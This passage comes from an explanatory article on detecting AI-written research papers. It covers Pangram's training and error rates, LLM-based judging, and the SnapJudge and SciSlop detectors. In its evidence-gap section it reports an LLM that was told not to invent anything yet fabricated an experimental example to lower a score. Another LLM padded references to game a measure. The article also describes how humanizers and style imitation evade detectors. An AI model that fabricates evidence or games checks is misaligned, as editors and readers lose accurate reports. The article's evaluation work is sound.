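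To prevent this, Emi and Spero had an LLM write a "synthetic mirror" of each human text in the training set. For a student essay, they asked the LLM for a suitable title and then for an essay with that title, about as long as the original. For some texts they also supplied the opening sentences, which pushed the LLM towards the author's style and made the pair harder to tell apart. They removed obvious giveaways, such as a first line announcing "Sure, here is an essay".

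Adding more pairs at random soon stopped helping. Performance levelled off at around 40,000 examples for each type of text, and with 100,000 the accuracy still couldn't get above 98 percent. Most pairs were so easy that the classifier had nothing more to learn from them. Emi and Spero therefore went looking for difficult ones, a process called hard negative mining:

1. They trained a first classifier on a sample of human texts and their mirrors.
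2. They ran it on the large pool of human texts and collected those it wrongly flagged.
3. They took up to 10,000 of these mistakes from nearly every type of text and had LLMs write a mirror of each.
4. They added the mistakes and their mirrors to the training set, trained again, and repeated the process until the classifier stopped improving.

If the first classifier flags a stiff, formulaic paper by a human author, the training set for the next round includes that paper, labelled as human, and an LLM's paper on the same subject. Stiffness no longer separates the two, so the classifier must learn another difference. The false-positive rate fell from 1.54 to 0.04 percent on scientific papers kept out of the mining, and from 2.29 to 0.02 percent across all types of text.

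### How Pangram scores a long paper

Pangram 4, released in July 2026, labels passages within a document as human, AI-assisted or AI-generated. Utomo's *Pangram 4* (2026) explains the method using Pangram's model card, which describes how the model works and how well it performs. The detector splits the text into overlapping windows of 512 tokens and estimates a label for every token. Where two windows overlap, it averages the estimates. It then works out the most likely sequence of labels for the whole document and rounds the boundaries to complete sentences, so a labelled passage is usually at least two sentences long. According to Pangram, an earlier version, 3.1, was accurate only to passages of about 75 words.

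The document as a whole also gets a label. It is "human" if at least 90 percent of the characters are in human passages, "AI" if at least 80 percent are in AI-generated ones, and "mixed" otherwise. This rule can hide entire AI-written sections of a research paper. In a 6,000-word manuscript, a 250-word abstract and a 300-word conclusion make up about 9 percent of the text, so if an LLM wrote only those two sections, the document label is still "human". An editor who wants to find them needs to look at the labels within the text.

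Pangram 4's document percentages are shares of the text, unlike the scores that Yuan described. Pangram 4 also scores each passage separately, adding the probability that it is AI-generated to half the probability that it is AI-assisted. If both probabilities are 0.4, the score is 0.6, which is neither a share of the text nor the probability that an LLM wrote the passage.

The surrounding text can change a passage's label. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (2026), the essayist Freddie deBoer describes submitting a 300-word section of an old essay to Pangram, which labelled it 100 percent AI with high confidence. When he submitted the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including the same section, Pangram labelled it 100 percent human, also with high confidence. We have only deBoer's word that he wrote the essay without an LLM, but at least one of the two results must be wrong. He ran these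 tests shortly before the release of Pangram 4. Utomo expects the new version's finer labels to reduce the problem but not remove it, and recommends scanning complete documents.

Some parts of a paper are unsuitable for scanning. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the model card for the detector's previous version, warns of more false positives in reference sections, bullet-point lists, technical instructions, templated writing and dense equations. The detector therefore cannot reliably judge much of a mathematics paper.

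### How often is Pangram wrong?

Pangram's most quoted figure is a false-positive rate of 0.0041 percent, or about one mistake in 24,000 documents. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* attributes the figure to the company's own benchmarks. According to Utomo, Pangram 4 flagged 41 of the benchmark's one million human-written English web texts. Web pages differ from research papers, so the company figures that Masrour and colleagues give for version 3.3 are more relevant to journals. That version flagged 0.02 percent of 62,971 human-written academic texts and 0.01 percent of 65,053 biomedical papers.

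Outside researchers have used much smaller samples:

- *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), an audit by researchers at the University of Chicago, compared Pangram with GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open-source detector. The researchers proposed a "policy cap", which means that an institution first decides how many false positives it will tolerate, for example 0.5 percent, and then compares detectors at that level. According to Chicago Booth, the university's business school, only Pangram met their standard on text from all four LLMs in the audit.
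- Epoch AI collected 495 passages of about 500 words from 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. It then had three LLMs write 297 passages on similar topics from short, plain prompts.
- *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period in which AI text should have been rare or absent.
- Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested Pangram 4.1 on documents from 24 public datasets, including peer reviews, student essays and academic writing. One of the researchers works at Pangram, so this test is only partly independent.

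| Test | Pangram version | Human texts flagged | AI-generated texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, academic writing | 3.3 | 0.02% of 62,971 | 0.00% of 48,443 |
| Company, English | 4 | 41 of 1,000,000 | 0.34% of 519,993 |
| Epoch AI, plain prompts | 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 4 | 2 of 20,100 | not measured on these pages |
| Desai and colleagues | 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | about 3% |

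As with Richard She's 1,000 papers from 2021, finding no mistakes only limits how high the true error rate could be. By the same calculation, the limit is about one in 165 for Epoch AI's 495 passages and one in 3,200 for the 9,687 documents. Utomo estimates that confirming a rate of one mistake in 24,000 would take around 73,000 clean human samples. The outside tests therefore support a rate below roughly one in 3,000 for ordinary English prose, which is very good, but they can't confirm the company's figure.

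Pangram 4's performance in languages other than English is less certain. Its developer reports missing 1.24 percent of AI-generated texts across 18 languages, while *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that it missed 29 percent in a non-English benchmark. The samples differ, but the outside result is reason for a journal that publishes in another language to run its own test before using the detector.

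Two good detectors can also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero classed 108 of the first group as human and 10 of the second as AI or mixed. The choice of detector could therefore change the result for about a fifth of the flagged articles. The comparison can't show which detector was right, because nobody knew who had written the articles.

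### Asking an ordinary LLM

A specialised classifier may no longer be necessary. Desai and colleagues gave general-purpose LLMs a single document and a prompt asking who wrote it, without examples or web access. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 percent of the fully AI-generated texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, and flagged one of the 9,687 human-written documents. Older models did much worse. On a smaller sample, accuracy at judging the prose rose from 55 percent for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

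Price could matter to a journal with thousands of submissions. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents averaging 751 words at $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. At Pangram's list price of 5 cents per 100 words, checking a 6,000-word paper costs $3.

An LLM can also quote the passages behind its judgement, which a classifier can't do. But its explanations aren't always sound. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date from before the arrival of LLMs as proof that a human wrote the text. When it used this argument on human texts that an LLM had rewritten or polished, its accuracy in judging the prose fell from 80 to 35 percent. Such a date shows when the events took place or when someone wrote a first draft, but an LLM may have reworded the text since.

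### Imitated and edited prose

Most authors who want to get an AI-generated paper past a detector would use more than a plain prompt. Epoch AI gave each LLM five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The detector Pangram missed 30 of the 297 resulting pieces, or 10 percent. It missed 25 of the 99 scientific pieces, including 16 of the 33 written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPTZero and Originality.ai also did worst on scientific writing, missing 24 and 29 percent of those pieces respectively.

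Epoch AI counted a "mixed" label as a miss because an LLM had written every word. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's overall miss rate from 10 percent to 6 percent. The test used Pangram 3.3.2, and Pangram 4 may do better. The result still matters to editors because anyone can paste five passages into a chatbot, and academic papers are easy to find.

LLM editing is a more common problem, since so many researchers use LLMs to polish their own text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on abstracts from 2013–2015, before anyone could have used ChatGPT. Pangram flagged none of the originals, but it flagged 64 percent after an LLM had lightly edited them in a way that publishers' guidelines allow. It flagged 80 percent of edited abstracts from 2023–2025. GPTZero flagged 38 percent of the edited older abstracts and 49 percent of the edited newer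 ones.

Whether those flags are mistakes depends on how the editor interprets them. The test flagged any score of 0.50 or more, and Pangram 3.3 defines scores between 0.50 and 0.75 as moderate AI assistance. A flag can therefore fairly describe an abstract that an LLM has edited. An editor who treats such a flag as proof that an LLM produced the research or wrote the paper from scratch is making a false accusation.

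More editing doesn't reliably make detection easier. Pangram has reported that its detector labelled heavily AI-edited student essays as fully human 41 percent of the time. This doesn't contradict the result for scientific abstracts, which are a different kind of text, but it means an editor can't judge how much help an author had by whether a paper was flagged. This is partly because there is no agreed definition of AI-edited text. Desai and colleagues counted any human text that had passed through an LLM as AI prose, even though the lightest edits in one of their datasets changed a median of only 2 percent of the words. Pangram applies the label "AI-assisted" only once the changes pass a certain amount, so Desai and colleagues left it out of that part of their comparison.

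A detector's false-positive rate also depends on which labels are counted as AI use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both detectors very rarely labelled one as AI, but Pangram's false-positive rate was much higher when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels. The very low error rates that companies advertise therefore don't apply to a journal that rejects papers labelled "mixed".

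Evidence conflicts on how well detectors catch AI text that has been reworded by humanizers, tools designed to evade detection. Pangram says its Pangram 4 detector catches AI text in 98.83 percent of cases across 13 common humanizers, according to The Decoder. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that detectors caught fewer than 4 percent of AI rewrites after humanizing. The tests may have used different humanizers and different versions of Pangram, and a detector trained on one humanizer's output may still fail on another's.

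### What the wording can't reveal

Even a perfect prose detector would only identify whether an LLM wrote the text, so an editor who used it to reject papers would turn away careful experiments that an LLM wrote up and publish invented results that a researcher wrote up by hand.

Emi and Spero themselves warn that AI detection cannot reliably establish whether a text is true. A sentence reporting 40 patients does not show whether those patients existed. To find out whether the research took place, an editor needs evidence from outside the text, such as the raw data, code or laboratory records.

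A detector is no better at finding errors in research that did take place, because a mistake such as a wrong sign in an equation doesn't change the surrounding wording. The parts of a paper that reviewers would check most closely are also those that detectors handle badly or users remove before scanning. Richard She, for example, removed the methods sections, equations, tables and references from the biomedical papers before running Pangram.

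Desai and colleagues come closest to looking beyond the prose. They also asked LLMs who had come up with a document's ideas, meaning what the author decided to say, including the claims and the organisation. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 97 percent of the time on the smaller sample. An editor could use this to separate a researcher who had help with English from one who asked a chatbot for a theory. But it shows only where the ideas came from, not whether they are good. A person can have a bad idea or repeat a decades-old result, and an LLM can suggest an experiment worth doing. Deciding whether a paper is worth a reviewer's time means comparing it with earlier work and following its argument from the introduction to the evidence. Pangram checks windows of a few hundred words for signs of an LLM and doesn't compare a claim on the first page with the table meant to support it.

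## How does a detector find slop that reads well?

In October 2026, two research groups published detectors that examine more than a paper's wording. *Science or Slop?* (Oh et al.) introduced SciSlop, which counts places where one part of a paper should connect with another but doesn't. SnapJudge examines images of pages for signs that an LLM wrote the mathematics. An editor could use SnapJudge on proofs, which existing detectors handle badly, but only SciSlop checks for weak reasoning.

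### Detecting AI-written mathematics from page images

People who scan a PDF with a prose detector usually extract the text first, which badly damages the formulas. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) tested whether this step loses evidence of who wrote the text. They took proofs and ordinary paragraphs from arXiv papers submitted between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT. For each passage, they gave an LLM the rest of the paper and asked it to write the missing part in the same style. Fifteen LLMs wrote about 92,000 of these replacements.

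The team trained one detector on LaTeX, the code in which most mathematicians write their papers, another on extracted text, and a third, SnapJudge, on images of the same passages. Editors and readers rarely have the LaTeX, so the results for text and images matter most to them. The table gives the share of passages by five leading LLMs that each detector caught.

| Detector | Input | AI-written prose caught | AI-written proofs caught |
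|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4, its own labels | Extracted text | 69% | 32% |
| Pangram 4, threshold reset | Extracted text | 87% | 66% |
| Text detector by Huang and colleagues | Extracted text | 92% | 88% |
| SnapJudge | Page image | 93% | 92% |

In the last three rows, the threshold allows one false alarm per 1,000 human-written passages. Most of the improvement on proofs seems to come from training on mathematics, because the team's text detector already caught 88 percent and the images added 4 points. The comparison also favours the new detectors somewhat, since they were trained on passages made the same way as the test passages. Huang and colleagues could afford to run Pangram on only 3,000 human-written passages, so its reset threshold depends on about three false alarms.

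The team scanned mathematics papers on arXiv and found that the share of passages that looked AI-generated rose from almost nothing before 2023 to 23.1 percent of prose and 17.6 percent of proofs in August 2026. These figures are weak evidence about quality, because SnapJudge appears to detect habits of presentation, which correct and incorrect proofs can share. Huang and colleagues rejected the explanation that AI-written proofs stand out because they contain more errors. Detecting presentation is suitable for SnapJudge because it is meant to help enforce rules on disclosing AI use and to give credit to the right people.

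### What goes wrong between the parts

One AI-generated paper that Oh and colleagues examined presents Delta-Prefill Switching, a method that makes a language model produce text faster. The conclusion states that the method is robust to the choice of threshold, a setting the user picks. The paper contains a table of results for different thresholds, but only the table's own section refers to it. Someone reading the conclusion must therefore trust the claim or look for the evidence. Each sentence reads well, and a detector that scores a few hundred words at a time would be unlikely to flag the missing reference.

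Oh and colleagues argue that gaps like this, which they call scientific slop, recur in AI-generated papers even when each part looks plausible. They group the gaps under structure (how sections build on one another), argument (how the paper supports its claims and uses earlier work) and artifacts (what the figures, tables and examples let a reader inspect). SciSlop has two measures for each group.

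A paraphrasing tool can remove machine-like wording from a whole manuscript in one pass, but it won't connect a conclusion to the right table, because that requires knowing which result supports which claim. Oh and colleagues therefore expect scientific slop to be harder to remove than the signs that prose detectors use.

SciSlop also differs from Pangram in that researchers specified what to look for instead of letting a classifier find its own signs. An editor can therefore check a result such as "No other section refers to Table 3" by reading the manuscript, which isn't possible with a 90 percent probability of AI authorship.

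SciSlop works from a paper's LaTeX code, where commands mark each heading, citation and reference to a figure. For papers available only as PDFs, Oh and colleagues used software to rebuild this structure. They gave the prose detectors in their comparison a version without figures, tables or captions, and with placeholders for citations and cross-references. Binoculars, one of those detectors, therefore lacked most of the material that SciSlop counts, which helps explain why it identified the AI paper in 68.7 percent of matched pairs, compared with 85.9 percent for SciSlop.

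### Cross-section references

Every SciSlop measure is a share:

score = units that show the pattern / all units

A score of 0 means no unit shows the pattern, and 1 means all of them do. Dividing by the total number of units keeps a long paper from scoring higher just because it has more sections or sentences, the kind of problem that distorted the word-count estimates for astronomy.

For cross-section references, the units are the paper's sections and every labelled figure, table, equation, algorithm and theorem. A unit counts as slop if no section other than its own refers to it. The idea is that later sections of a well-argued paper use what earlier sections established, as when the experiments rely on the method and the conclusion relies on the results.

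Suppose a paper has five sections, two figures and three tables, for a total of 10 units. The experiments section refers to the method section and to Figure 1, which is in the method section. The conclusion refers to the main results in Table 1. The paper doesn't mention the other seven units outside their own sections, so the score is 0.7.

Now suppose the introduction ends with a standard roadmap, such as "Section 2 reviews earlier work, Section 3 describes our method". The score stays at 0.7. SciSlop doesn't count roadmaps because an author can write one from the table of contents, without using anything in the sections it lists. It doesn't count references to an appendix either.

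A score of 0.7 may be ordinary, because authors seldom have reason to refer back to a conclusion, and a small table may matter only where it appears. When Oh and colleagues had an LLM revise AI-generated papers to remove slop, their average score on this measure fell to 0.66 below the human average. Since no score can be negative, the human average should be at least 0.66. But the same reasoning for repeated text would mean that at least two in five sentences in human papers mostly repeat earlier sections. That is hard to believe, so the exact figure is doubtful. It still seems clear that human-written papers often show the pattern too, and that an editor can't interpret a score without comparing it with those of similar papers.

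The measure also counts references regardless of whether they are useful. When an LLM was given the definition of the fault and a list of places to fix, it rewrote the conclusion about Delta-Prefill Switching with references to three sections, three tables and two figures. Most of these references only told the reader where to look. A more careful revision added one reference, to the table of thresholds, and explained that every threshold of 32 or more beat the standard method. The cluttered revision gets the better score even though the careful one connects the claim to its evidence.

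### Macro redundancy

A paper can also fail to develop because its later sections repeat the earlier ones. Macro redundancy is the share of sentences recycled from an earlier section, including the abstract. A sentence counts as recycled if at least half of its tokens belong to eight-token runs that already appear in an earlier section. The measure ignores sentences shorter than eight tokens.

For example, a 20-word sentence in a conclusion might share an unbroken run of 12 words with the introduction. If each word is one token, all 12 count as copied, because each belongs to a repeated run of at least eight. That is 60 percent of the sentence, so SciSlop marks it. If the sentence shared two separate runs of seven words, 14 of its 20 words would come from the introduction, but none would count because neither run reaches eight.

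The measure therefore detects copied text but misses ideas repeated in different words. A conclusion that merely rewords the introduction scores 0, even though it adds nothing, and LLMs are good at rewording. A paper scores higher if its human author pastes two sentences from the abstract into the introduction, which many readers would consider lazy but which hardly harms the reasoning.

### Argument graph

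The argument graph measure looks only at a paper's introduction. It checks whether the sentence that best prepares the reader for a claim comes before that claim.

1. An LLM labels each sentence of the introduction. The key claims are those that present the work as better than earlier methods, point out a limitation of previous research or state a design choice. The model labels the sentences three times, and the majority decides.
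2. A second, smaller LLM calculates how probable the words of each claim are by themselves and how probable they become after each of the other sentences.
3. The sentence that raises the probability most counts as the claim's supporting context.
4. SciSlop marks the claim if that sentence comes after it.

The quantity in the second step, for a claim *i* and another sentence *j*, is

pmi(*j* → *i*) = average of [log *p*(token | sentence *j* and the claim so far) − log *p*(token | the claim so far)]

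The average covers all the claim's tokens except the first. PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of how much one piece of text helps to predict another. This method uses next-word probabilities, as prose detectors do, but uses them to match claims with their context.

Suppose an introduction contains these four sentences:

1. Programmers lose hours to bugs that automated tests miss.
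2. Our tool repairs these bugs more reliably than earlier ones.
3. Earlier tools ignore the error trace, which records where a program failed.
4. Our tool uses the trace to decide which lines to rewrite.

Suppose sentence 2 is a key claim, and its average log probability per token is −3.0 alone, −2.7 when placed after sentence 1, −2.5 after sentence 3 and −2.1 after sentence 4. The increases are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. Sentence 4 gives the largest increase, so it is the supporting context. Because sentence 4 comes after the claim in the paper, SciSlop marks the claim as unprepared.

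Many good writers would choose this order, though, because it gives the main point first and then explains it. In a real case from Oh and colleagues, an AI-generated paper on repairing computer code first stated that information from a running program can guide a model to the right part of the code, and only later introduced a system that does this. Moving the claim after the description of the system reduced the paper's score from 0.33 to 0, but it's not obvious that this helped readers much.

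A second difficulty is that a sentence can raise the probability an LLM assigns to a claim without supporting it, simply by using the same technical terms. The LLM has no information about whether the tool is more reliable, and the measure doesn't check the claim against the results section.

Other research suggests that the order of an introduction is at best a weak sign of AI authorship. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) compared introductions using CARS ("create a research space"), a standard account of how introductions describe a field, then point out a gap in it, then explain how the new work fills that gap. Introductions by Anthropic's Claude were among the closest in structure to the human originals. A reader who didn't know where each text came from still identified 108 of 120 introductions correctly. The reader could judge by style as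 well as structure, so they may have recognized Claude's introductions by something other than the order of the argument. In Oh and colleagues' own tests, the argument graph was the weakest of the six measures at telling AI-generated papers from human ones.

### Citation isolation

Researchers cite earlier work partly to show how their own study relates to it. A related-work section that describes one paper per sentence, without comparing any of them, reads like an annotated list. Citation isolation measures how much of the introduction and related-work section takes this form.

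SciSlop checks each sentence that contains a citation and counts it as isolated unless it cites two works, names a second work without formally citing it, or links two works with an expression from a fixed list. The score is the fraction of these sentences that are isolated, so 12 out of 20 gives 0.6. If a paper has fewer than eight sentences with citations, SciSlop marks the score as weak evidence.

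One AI-generated paper included a sentence describing CALM, a system that speeds up text generation by letting the model stop early when it is confident. The sentence seemed accurate, judging from the manuscript, but it didn't relate CALM to anything else. A revision added that another system, InfMem, makes its stopping decisions for larger chunks of text. The revised sentence passes because the reader learns how the two systems differ.

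The measure counts a sentence such as "Unlike Smith, we do not assume that the data are complete" as isolated, because it relates Smith's work only to the present paper. Yet Oh and colleagues themselves explain that citations matter because they show what a paper builds on or differs from, as this sentence does. "Several studies have examined this problem [3, 4]" passes because it cites two works, although it describes neither. It would pass even if both references were hallucinated, since the measure doesn't look them up.

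### Figure exposition

Many computer science papers include a diagram of the method, with boxes for its components and arrows for the flow of data. Oh and colleagues consider such a diagram slop when it includes material that belongs in the text, because the extra words make the method harder to follow.

A vision model, an AI system that can read images, first transcribes the text in the diagram. SciSlop then checks the transcript for six kinds of extra content:

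- a key that explains the symbols or colours;
- a comparison with another method;
- experimental details, such as the settings of a particular run;
- marks that judge something as good or bad;
- a box that states the paper's main point;
- numbered stages.

A diagram with three of these six kinds scores 0.5. One AI-generated paper had a diagram with that score, which included labels such as "Stage 1: Rollout Generation" and a legend explaining what the orange, purple and green boxes meant. After image-editing software erased six of the eight phrases that SciSlop had marked, the score fell to 0.17 because only one kind remained.

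This measure has the least obvious connection to reasoning. Good diagrams often have legends and numbered steps, which may help readers who are new to a method. The measure is most justified when a diagram is so full of results and slogans that readers can't find the method.

It was also the only measure that still needed human judgement. Fixed text patterns identify five of the six kinds, but a single reader had to decide, for 80 figures, whether each number in a diagram was a constant of the method or a setting of one experiment. A journal that wanted to apply the measure to every submission would need to assign someone to this task or find a way to automate it.

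### Evidence gap

The evidence gap measure is meant to find papers that report results without showing the examples behind them. For instance, a paper might report that a system answered 84 percent of questions correctly but never show a question or an answer. Readers then can't check whether the questions were trivial, whether a "correct" answer makes sense, or what the failures look like.

This check applies only if the main text contains a results table with at least two rows of data and four numbers. Each paper as a whole scores 0 if it shows a concrete input, output or case anywhere, including in the appendix, and 1 otherwise. A caption that announces an example or a failure is enough, and so is a long quotation outside the related-work section.

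One example may be very little evidence for a paper with thousands of results, and authors can choose their best case. Authors with long appendices also have more places to include an example. But if a paper has none, a reviewer can reasonably ask for one, which is a more specific request than a reviewer could make from a prose detector's score.

SciSlop doesn't check whether an example is real. Oh and colleagues told an LLM to close the gap in one paper without inventing anything. The LLM added a physics question about a rubber ball that falls 5 metres, with responses and numbers. None of this appeared in the manuscript or the experiment's records, but the invented example still reduced the score from 1 to 0. An honest revision of the same paper stated that it relied on overall scores and showed no individual cases. Oh and colleagues recorded a score of 0.5 for papers revised this way.

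### Combining the six scores

Four of the measures are counts that an ordinary program can make from the LaTeX code. Only the argument graph and figure exposition need AI models. Oh and colleagues used versions of Qwen2.5, a family of models that anyone can download, so a journal could run SciSlop on its own computers without sending confidential manuscripts to an outside company.

The table completes the invented paper from the cross-reference example.

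| Group | Measure | Units | Units showing the pattern | Score | Needs an AI model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Cross-section references | 10 sections, figures and tables | 7 | 0.70 | No |
| Structure | Macro redundancy | 150 sentences | 30 | 0.20 | No |
| Argument | Argument graph | 5 key claims | 2 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Argument | Citation isolation | 20 citing sentences | 12 | 0.60 | No |
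| Artifacts | Figure exposition | 6 kinds of extra content | 3 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Artifacts | Evidence gap | 1 paper | 1 | 1.00 | No |

SciSlop averages the scores within each group and then averages the groups. Structure comes to 0.45, argument to 0.50 and artifacts to 0.75, so the paper's overall score is

(0.45 + 0.50 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.57

A higher score means more slop, but the score is neither the probability that an LLM wrote the paper nor the percentage of the paper that is slop.

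If a measure doesn't apply, SciSlop leaves it out of the average, which happens often. Among 1,177 human-written papers submitted to ICLR, the evidence gap applied to 869 and figure exposition to only 662. Leaving a measure out doubles the weight of the other one in its group. If the invented paper dropped its cluttered method diagram, its artifacts score would depend entirely on the missing example and rise to 1. The overall score would rise from 0.57 to 0.65, even though nothing else had changed.

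The equal weights also mean that an author can lower the score most by fixing the easiest fault. Connecting all seven unused sections, figures and tables to the rest of the argument requires a good understanding of the whole paper, and it lowers the overall score from 0.57 to 0.45. Adding one example to the appendix instead lowers the score to 0.40, whether or not the example is genuine.

The calculation does not compare the numbers in the text with the data behind them. A write-up of an experiment nobody performed, like Wimmer's, could therefore score well if its sections referred to one another and it included an invented example. Oh and colleagues describe the six measures as an initial view and suggest that future versions examine how a study's question, methods and evidence support its conclusions as a whole.

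## How well does the whole-paper detector work?

Oh and colleagues tested SciSlop on 390 AI-generated papers, each paired with a human-written paper on a similar problem. SciSlop identified the AI-generated paper in 85.9 percent of the pairs, well ahead of every prose detector tested. It did much worse at flagging papers one at a time, as an editor would need it to do.

### The 390 pairs

The benchmark, SciSlopBench, contains 390 AI-generated papers, 143 of them written by the AI system FARS. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a 417-hour run in which the system produced 166 papers on AI research, at about $1,120 each. The other 247 benchmark papers are submissions to Agents4Science 2025, an online conference that required an AI system as the main author of every paper but allowed human co-authors.

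To find a human-written partner for each paper, Oh and colleagues looked first among the works it cited. A candidate had to meet four conditions:

- Human authorship: the first arXiv version dates from 2024 or earlier, or the paper is an ICLR 2026 submission in which Pangram found at most 5 percent AI text.
- Acceptance: a leading conference or journal had accepted it, and not just for a workshop.
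- Contribution: it is the same kind of paper, such as a new method, a dataset or a survey.
- Source: its LaTeX code is available, with a main text of at least 2,500 words in at least four sections.

The date is weak evidence of human authorship, since many researchers were already using LLMs in 2024. An LLM then used titles and abstracts to pick the candidate closest in topic. If no cited paper qualified, the search moved to 2,690 accepted ICLR 2026 papers.

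The team left out 22 FARS papers that had no suitable partner, but kept all 247 Agents4Science papers. Only 185 of the 247 have a partner that meets the full matching rule. The other 62 cover subjects that ICLR rarely publishes, such as physics, medicine and finance, and 22 of those 62 share at most a broad research area with their partner.

### Results on the benchmark

Oh and colleagues compared SciSlop with three prose detectors and two AI reviewers. One of the prose detectors, NTS, tests how the probabilities an LLM assigns to a text change with temperature, which controls how random the LLM's word choices are. The AI reviewers read the full paper and rate it as a conference reviewer would. They weren't built to detect AI authorship, so the team treated a lower rating as a sign that AI wrote the paper.

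| System or measure | Pairwise accuracy | AUROC | AI papers caught at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SciSlop, combined score** | 85.9% | 0.854 | 27.2% |
| Cross-section references | 90.5% | 0.895 | 64.8% |
| Figure exposition | 80.9% | 0.786 | 36.4% |
| Citation isolation | 79.3% | 0.782 | 44.4% |
| Evidence gap | 76.4% | 0.765 | 0.0% |
| Macro redundancy | 72.3% | 0.727 | 46.7% |
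| Argument graph | 58.6% | 0.584 | 15.9% |
| **Prose detectors** | | | |
| Binoculars | 68.7% | 0.683 | 23.8% |
| DetectGPT | 63.8% | 0.623 | 14.6% |
| NTS | 62.6% | 0.607 | 12.3% |
| **AI reviewers** | | | |
| CycleReviewer | 68.5% | 0.689 | 5.4% |
| AI Scientist reviewer | 61.5% | 0.613 | 14.6% |

With 390 pairs, the margin of error on SciSlop's accuracy is about 3.5 percentage points, so its 17-point lead over Binoculars isn't luck. But stronger competitors exist than the two AI reviewers in the table. CycleReviewer has only 8 billion parameters, and the AI Scientist reviewer ran on Qwen2.5, a 2024 model. The results of Desai and colleagues suggest that a current model that reads the whole paper might do far better than either.

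The team didn't test Pangram either. At least 142 of the human-written papers come from the ICLR 2026 pool, which includes only papers that Pangram had already judged to be almost entirely human. Testing Pangram on those pairs would have been circular, but the team could have run it on pairs whose human paper predates 2025. Given Pangram's record on fully AI-generated text, it would probably beat SciSlop at identifying AI authorship. The main reason to use SciSlop would then be that it shows an editor which connections are missing.

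Cross-section references alone do better than the combined score, and the simplest explanation is that the score weights every measure equally. The argument graph is only a little better than guessing, yet it counts as much as citation isolation. Oh and colleagues could have raised the accuracy by giving the best measures more weight, but they would then have needed a new set of papers to check that the improvement was real.

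### Why flagging papers is harder than ranking pairs

Suppose a journal receives 100 AI-generated and 100 human-written papers like those in the benchmark, and sets its threshold to flag five of the human-written ones. The combined score would catch 27 of the AI-generated papers. Cross-section references alone would catch 65.

To be flagged, an AI-generated paper has to score higher than about 95 percent of all the human-written papers, not just the one it is paired with. Matching by topic explains little of the difference, because AUROC, which is calculated without topic matching, is almost the same as the pairwise accuracy.

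The difficulty comes from a minority of human-written papers with very high slop scores. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.854 would catch about 44 percent of AI-generated papers at this threshold. This detector catches 27 percent, which suggests that more human-written papers than expected score near the top.

The evidence gap measure may be partly responsible. It has only two possible scores, so a threshold must flag either every paper without an example or none of them. More than 5 percent of the human-written papers evidently lack an example, which is why the measure detects nothing at this false-positive rate. In the combined score, a missing example normally adds 0.17, or 0.33 if the paper has no method diagram to assess, which can be enough to move a sound paper close to the threshold.

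The threshold is also uncertain because 5 percent of 390 is only about 20 papers. A slightly different selection of human-written papers could change the result noticeably.

### Do reviewers mark down the same papers?

If SciSlop detects weak reasoning, its scores should also help separate good human-written papers from bad ones. ICLR is convenient for testing this because it publishes ratings and decisions for both rejected and accepted papers. Oh and colleagues scored 1,177 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025, including 590 rejected and 587 accepted papers.

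A curve fitted to the FARS pairs converts each slop score into an estimated probability that AI wrote the paper. After adjusting for differences between years, the average probability fell from 26 percent for papers that reviewers rated 2 to 12 percent for papers rated 9, or about two percentage points for each step in the rating. The relationship is too weak to judge an individual paper by, since the detector estimated that most papers were written by humans even in the worst-rated group.

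In each of the nine years, though, a rejected paper was more likely than not to have a higher slop score than an accepted one. If slop scores had nothing to do with acceptance, the chance of that happening in all nine years would be 1 in 512. The prose detectors did worse than chance in most of their comparisons, scoring accepted papers as more AI-like than rejected ones. This may be because accepted papers have more polished, and therefore more predictable, prose.

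The sample probably makes the trend look stronger than it would in an ordinary year. The team selected papers so that every year included ratings from 2 to 9, and took every available paper at the extremes. A normal set of submissions has many more papers in the middle, where reviewers often disagree.

A second test used 691 submissions to ICLR 2026. Submissions with higher SciSlop scores tended to have lower overall ratings and lower scores for soundness, presentation and contribution. SciSlop was the only system with a statistically significant link in the expected direction for all four.

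This second result is harder to interpret because the team deliberately included papers in which Pangram had found a lot of AI text. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) analyzed all of the roughly 19,000 submissions to the same conference and found that average review scores fell as the amount of AI text rose. Slop scores could therefore follow the ratings partly because both are related to AI use. The ratings also aren't purely human. Emi, a co-founder of Pangram, classed 21 percent of the reviews as fully AI-generated and found that AI involvement in a review went with higher scores.

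Neither problem affects the early years of the first test. Authors and reviewers at the 2017 to 2022 conferences worked before ChatGPT existed, and slop scores were already linked to rejection. This is the best evidence that SciSlop measures something about quality as well as authorship.

It also means that, at the same threshold, the false-positive rate would probably be higher than 5 percent for a journal's submissions. Leading venues had accepted every human-written paper in the benchmark, but a journal also receives human-written papers that it will reject, and those tend to have higher slop scores. An editor looking for weak papers might not mind the extra flags, but an editor looking for AI authorship would be accusing people wrongly.

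### Can authors revise their way past it?

Oh and colleagues also had an LLM, Claude Haiku 4.5, revise the benchmark's AI-generated papers to see how much slop it could remove. They compared five approaches, each with up to three rounds of revision:

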